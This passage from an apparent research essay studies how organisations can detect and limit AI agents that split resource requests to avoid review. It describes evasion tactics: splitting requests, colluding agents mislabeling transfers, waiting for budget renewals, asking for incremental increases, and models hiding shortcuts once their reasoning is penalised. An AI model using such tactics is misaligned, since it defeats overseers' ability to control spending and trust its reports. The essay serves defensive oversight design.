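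For half of the flags to be right, the share of honest projects flagged would have to fall from 20% to about 4%. Adding a second test of the same quality would nearly achieve this if its mistakes were unrelated to the first test's. The two tests would then agree in flagging 32 misleading projects and 38 honest ones, so 46% of the projects flagged twice would be misleading. But the three measures above tend to make the same mistakes, because an honest project that grows will exceed its first estimate, make more requests, and have more past spending to mention.

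The test is more informative about a large group of projects than about any one of them. If a share $q$ of projects is misleading, the test flags a share of

$$0.8q+0.2(1-q)=0.2+0.6q$$

When 5% are misleading, it flags 23% of projects, and when 15% are, it flags 29%. If a developer compared 1,000 projects from before a round of training with 1,000 from after it, chance would typically shift the difference by about two percentage points, so a six-point rise would be hard to explain by chance. The developer would know that something had changed, but not which projects caused the rise. The comparison only works if the jobs are similarly difficult in both periods, because harder jobs also produce more honest overruns.

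### Changing the rules to see whether estimates follow

A log is much more informative if the approver varies the rules at random. Suppose an organisation has 300 similar projects. In a random half of them, the approver closely reviews any project with a stated total above 50 units. In the other half, the threshold is 100 units. The agents know which rule applies before they make their first request.

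An honest estimate depends on the job, so the average should be about the same in both groups. If the agents estimate 48 units on average under the first rule and 85 under the second, but use about 100 under both, surprises during the work are a poor explanation for the difference, because they would make the estimates too low by about the same amount in each group.

The stated total is better evidence than the size of individual requests. An honest agent might ask for 25 units at a time under one limit and 40 under another because the policy encourages requests of that size. It has less reason to change its forecast for the whole job, unless it plans to do the job with fewer resources. The auditor can check for that in the record of actual use. If the forecast and the actual use are both lower under the stricter rule, the agent has economised, as many of the American purchasing officers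 in Carril's study seem to have done.

The experiment needn't be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ units at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n\approx\frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

projects, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the estimates. If $\sigma$ is 30 units, a difference of 10 takes about 140 projects per group, but a difference of 35 takes only about a dozen.

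The approver could also judge each request separately in one group and the running total in the other. An agent that splits its requests mainly in the first group is responding to the chance to avoid review of the total. Neither experiment shows whether approvals taught it to split requests. An agent might also behave better if it realised it was in an experiment, so it would help to make the variation part of ordinary operations.

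### Budgets and the people who approve

Unlike a log, an aggregate budget (a fixed limit on the running total) can stop an agent from getting too much if the approver keeps to it.

There is some evidence that budgets and running totals help people limit their spending. In *Escalation and De-escalation of Commitment in Response to Sunk Costs* (1995), Heath argued that people set mental budgets for a type of expense and track their spending against them. Participants often stopped investing once they reached the budget, and were more likely to keep investing when they had set no budget or couldn't easily track what they had spent. Splitting a request into small steps makes spending harder to track, so a visible running total should help a human approver resist such requests.

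But the participants also stopped when spending another dollar would have returned more than a dollar. A budget that the approver treats as final can leave honest projects unfinished after bad luck, as can a firm policy against top-ups.

The form of the budget seems to matter too. *The Effect of an Initial Budget and Schedule Goal on Software Project Escalation* (Lee, Keil and Kasi, 2012) reports a laboratory experiment with 349 information technology professionals. Very difficult budget and schedule goals limited escalation, and so did very specific ones. On this evidence, an estimate of "between 50 and 150 units" would restrain an approver less than an estimate of 100. Making budgets very tight is riskier than making them specific, because honest projects would also run over more often.

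Naming a limit can even raise spending. BYU News' *Budgeting backfires* describes an experiment in which some shoppers said how much they would pay for a television, then chose between a better one for $18 above that price and a worse one for $18 below it. About 55% chose the more expensive one, compared with 31% of shoppers given the same choice without naming a price first. Those who had named a price also saw a bigger difference in quality between the two televisions. In another experiment, people who first said how much they planned to pay for a pen spent $2.10 on average, while the others spent $1.64.

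These shoppers were choosing for themselves and nothing held them to their figure, unlike a manager whose budget is enforced by software. Still, a manager who has settled on "about 100 units" may stop thinking about cost and accept 110 for a better result. An agent that has just won approval for its total would be well placed to make that offer.

### Laws that add purchases together

Public purchasing law limits officials' discretion over whether to add purchases together. The version of the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *13.003 Policy* (2025) that took effect on October 1, 2025, prohibits US federal officials from breaking up a requirement "merely to" use simpler procedures or avoid rules for larger purchases. Schwabe's *Part 13* (2025), which compares the old and new wording, shows that the government has been rewriting this section, so the exact text may change.

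Under the American wording, whether an official may split a purchase depends on the official's purpose, so one with another good reason for several purchases can make them. Article 5 of the European Union's Directive 2014/24 on public procurement focuses more on the effect. A public body may not subdivide a purchase if doing so takes it out of the directive's scope, unless objective reasons justify the split. The body has to estimate the whole value in advance, including any options and renewals. For supplies or services it buys regularly, it can base the estimate on what it paid for similar contracts over the previous twelve months.

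A test of effect would suit AI agents better than a test of purpose, since an agent's purpose is so hard to establish. The look-back rule is also useful because it doesn't depend on a forecast. If an agent received 20 units for the same kind of work in each of the last five months, the approver could treat its next request as part of an annual need of about 240 units, whatever the agent expected each time.

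There is little evidence on whether these rules work. Carril found little sign of splitting among American officials, who were under such a ban, but the study had no comparable group without a ban. In the Czech Republic, officials seem to have got around the thresholds partly by giving low estimates. Adding up estimates doesn't help if they are too low, so the running total has to include actual spending as well.

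### One account for many agents

A purchasing office has a limited number of people who can each make a small purchase, but an organisation can start a thousand agents in minutes. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi (2026) simulated what happens when software checks each agent's actions separately.

In the simulation, each agent buys supplies for one product line, with a maximum of $50,000 per order and a limit on how often it can order. The organisation is willing to risk losing up to $250,000 in a trading day. A price alert then makes every agent much more likely to buy. With 50 agents, every purchase passed the checks on single orders, yet losses averaged 2.4 times the $250,000 limit. Losses rose to 9.7 times the limit with 200 agents and 48 times with 1,000.

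The multiple grows almost exactly in proportion to the number of agents, because each agent has its own allowance while the organisation's limit stays at $250,000. The figure of 48 therefore results from assuming 1,000 agents and a fixed limit, not from anything the agents learned to do. An organisation with 1,000 purchasing agents would presumably accept a larger loss. But the simulation shows how badly a limit on each request can fail to limit the total.

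Mohammadi's alternative is a shared account. Before an order goes through, trusted software estimates how much of its value the organisation might lose even after cancellations and refunds. The average loss is 25% of the order, but the software charges 52%, which losses exceed only 5% of the time. It adds the charge to the accounts of the agent, the agent's workflow and the whole organisation, and refuses the order if any account would go over its limit. It checks and charges all three in one step, so two agents can't both claim the last of the money. With correct charges, losses stayed at about 0.48 times the limit however many agents there were.

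Mohammadi also simulated colluding agents splitting a $1.5 million transfer into pieces small enough to pass the checks on single actions. Those checks let the whole sum through, but the shared account let through only $459,000, however finely the agents divided the transfer. At a charge of 52%, $459,000 uses about $239,000 of the $250,000 allowance, which explains the limit. Restricting each agent to 5% of the shared account reduced the amount to $200,000.

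Delays in reporting losses also weaken a limit. A circuit breaker, which stops all the agents once losses reach the limit, allowed losses of 1.03 times the limit when it received loss data instantly, and 2.2 times when the data was delayed by as long as the burst of buying lasted. A company that relies on a cloud or model provider's spending cap should therefore check how old the spending figures are, whether the cap blocks the next charge or only sends a warning, and whether it covers one agent's access key or the whole account.

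Agents that create other agents can together spend more than any one agent's limit. Suppose each agent may spend 25 units without review, and on average creates 0.9 others with the same right. The first agent and its descendants then form a family of $1/(1-0.9)=10$ members on average, which can spend 250 units. Wang (2026), in *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly*, analyzes families like this and warns that an actual family can be much larger than the average, so a rule that limits only the average size isn't enough.

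Wang's solution is to give the first agent a single allowance that its descendants can divide but not copy. If agent $v$ holds $B_v$, spends $s_v$ itself and passes $B_u$ to each child $u$, then

$$s_v+\sum_u B_u\le B_v$$

An agent with 100 units could spend 40 and give two child agents 30 each. The child agents could divide their shares again, but the agent and all its descendants could never spend more than 100 in total. This limit handles the earlier case of five copies that each have a running total of 20, as long as the copies come from one agent. If a person starts them separately, they need a shared account at a higher level, such as Mohammadi's account for the organisation.

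Wang's allowance covers the risk of serious harm, not money or compute. The software deducts from it only when an agent gets permission to do something that could cause such harm. Agents that only explore in a sealed environment don't reduce the allowance, although they use compute, which Wang leaves to separate limits. In a simulation with an allowance of 0.05, deducting 0.01 for every agent created allowed at most five candidate solutions. Deducting it only for the one put into action allowed 14, and the results were 5.75% better.

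The organisation faces the same choice when an agent discloses its expected total. Suppose ten agents each expect to need 100 units, including a 20-unit pilot, and three of the pilots succeed. If the organisation sets aside each stated total at the start, it commits 1,000 units. If it deducts only what it grants, it uses $10\times 20+3\times 80=440$. Setting aside the full amount would also discourage honest estimates, because an agent that stated a lower total would leave more room for its other requests. It seems better to record the expected total and deduct only the grants, remembering that more than three pilots might succeed.

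Some software for single agents already separates limits on each action from limits on totals. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that extracts both kinds of limit from the user's instructions, such as $200 per transfer or three emails in total, and blocks anything that would exceed either kind. It tracks totals because harmless steps can add up to harm. For example, an agent with permission to restart a service could keep it permanently offline by restarting it repeatedly.

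The system also uses records of similar tasks to set a normal range, and it intervenes when an agent exceeds the 95th percentile for tool calls or text processed. On the hardest of four security benchmarks, it reduced the attack success rate from 38.7% to 16.5%. Those attacks came from malicious instructions hidden in documents, so the result doesn't show that the system would catch an agent that splits its own requests. But the method could give an approver an independent estimate to compare with the total an agent first states. About one honest task in twenty would still exceed the normal range.

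### Where total budgets fail

A total budget works only if requests are grouped correctly. If an agent can choose the label for each request, it can split one need across several purposes or budget lines, as Bower's managers did with their plant. In Mohammadi's simulation, colluding agents that passed off final transfers as refundable moved $1 million instead of $459,000, and losses exceeded the limit in 77% of runs. Mohammadi's remedy is to have trusted software assign the label based on the tool the agent uses and, when unsure, choose the matching label that counts most against the budget. Compute is easier to measure than risk, since a unit counts the same whatever the agent calls it, but software can't as easily tell which project the unit is for.

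Grouping too many requests together also causes mistakes. Five agents that each ask for 20 units on the same morning may be splitting one need between them, or they may have run into the same shortage. Mohammadi examined public test records in which agents working on different tasks read the same planted instruction. On average, 84% of the agents that read the same instruction took the same outside action. Agents can act alike without coordinating, so a sudden cluster of requests is weak evidence that they planned it.

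If a budget renews every week or month, an agent can wait for the next period and ask for more. In the simulation, an attacker who spread its activity over three budget periods got 72% of it through. A single fixed limit across all three periods either stopped nearly everything or changed nothing. An agent trained on approvals could learn to wait without planning to, because training would reinforce waiting if requests tended to fail late in the month and succeed early in the next.

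Once a budget is the main obstacle, an agent can also gain by asking for a larger one, and it could do this in small steps. Five approved increases of "just 10%" raise a 100-unit budget to 161 units. Du and colleagues' system has a mild version of this built in. When an agent exceeds the normal range, the system prompts it to reconsider and then multiplies the threshold by 1.5 to avoid constant interruptions. Four interventions raise a threshold of 17,000 tokens (pieces of text) to about 86,000. The limits taken from the user's instructions stay fixed, so an organisation that wanted a firm cap on compute would have to state it in those instructions.

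An approver can guard against a series of small requests by comparing every increase with the original budget rather than the latest one. Mohammadi's system leaves the ordinary budget unchanged and records each exception in a separate account, with a limit on how many exceptions an authority can grant. In Wang's system, a person's approval creates a new request that has to pass the same check and draw on the same allowance.

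A budget can also block useful work. Mohammadi's shared account allowed all the routine purchases before the price alert but only 14% of those during the rush. Afterwards, routine purchases had to wait until the budget renewed. Doubling the budget allowed more purchases during the rush, but losses then exceeded the organisation's limit in a third of runs. Allowing up to 50 approved exceptions per period brought the share of purchases allowed after the rush back to 93%, but added $75,000 in recorded risk.

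A shared budget also lets one agent use up what others need. When one workflow in the simulation misbehaved, another that was working properly could complete only 48% of its work. Giving each workflow its own share raised this to 89%. Agents that compete for a common pool have a reason to ask early and to ask for more than they need. When only a finished project counts, judging the running total of requests removes the gain from splitting them, but it doesn't remove this incentive, so an organisation could end up with padded requests instead of split ones.

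### Training against the log

If the log is used in training to deduct points whenever an agent looks suspicious, the agent may change only the behavior the log detects and continue the rest. For example, an agent that loses points for mentioning past spending can write that the job is 75% complete, and one that loses points for requesting between 23 and 25 units can ask for 22.

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) warns about penalising the evidence of a behaviour during training. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning as well. The share of shortcuts the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

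Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), adds that this was a small run and not part of any released model. Words related to cheating became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with cheating became 26% more common. In a comparable run where the penalty didn't cover the reasoning, the model mentioned its shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that penalizing the reasoning caused the model to mention its shortcuts less.

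If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 26% more, or 126, at the end, the number it left unmentioned would have risen from about 11 to about 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to about 80. An auditor who read only the reasoning would have seen slightly fewer shortcuts, even though the hidden ones had roughly quadrupled.

Training could also make the reasons that agents give in a request log less informative. If it penalised reasons that sound manipulative, an agent might keep splitting its requests but describe them in bland terms. The log would then lack the entries that could have helped an auditor most.

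Scoring the agent's estimate against what it actually used is safer, because the score depends on numbers that software records. The penalty has to cover both kinds of error. If only overruns cost points, the agent does best to state an enormous total. Suppose each unit over the estimate costs $k$ points and each unit under it costs 1 point. The agent then does best with an estimate that it expects to stay within a fraction

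$$\frac{k}{k+1}$$

of the time. With $k=3$, that is 75%, so about 25 of every 100 projects should run over. If 50 do, the estimates are systematically low, whether or not the agent means to mislead anyone. An agent could still cheat by using up spare units so that its spending matches its estimate, which is why the auditor would also want records of what similar jobs have needed.

Choosing agents by their logs has much the same effect as training them on the logs. An organisation that retires the agents with the most flags will keep some honest ones and some that split their requests in ways its measures miss. It therefore needs at least one measure that isn't used in training or in deciding which agents to keep. The experiment with randomly varied review limits is a good candidate. If it reveals misleading estimates, the developer can change the reward or the approver's rules and repeat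 the experiment on new projects. But retraining the agent repeatedly until the experiment no longer shows any would make the experiment part of the training.
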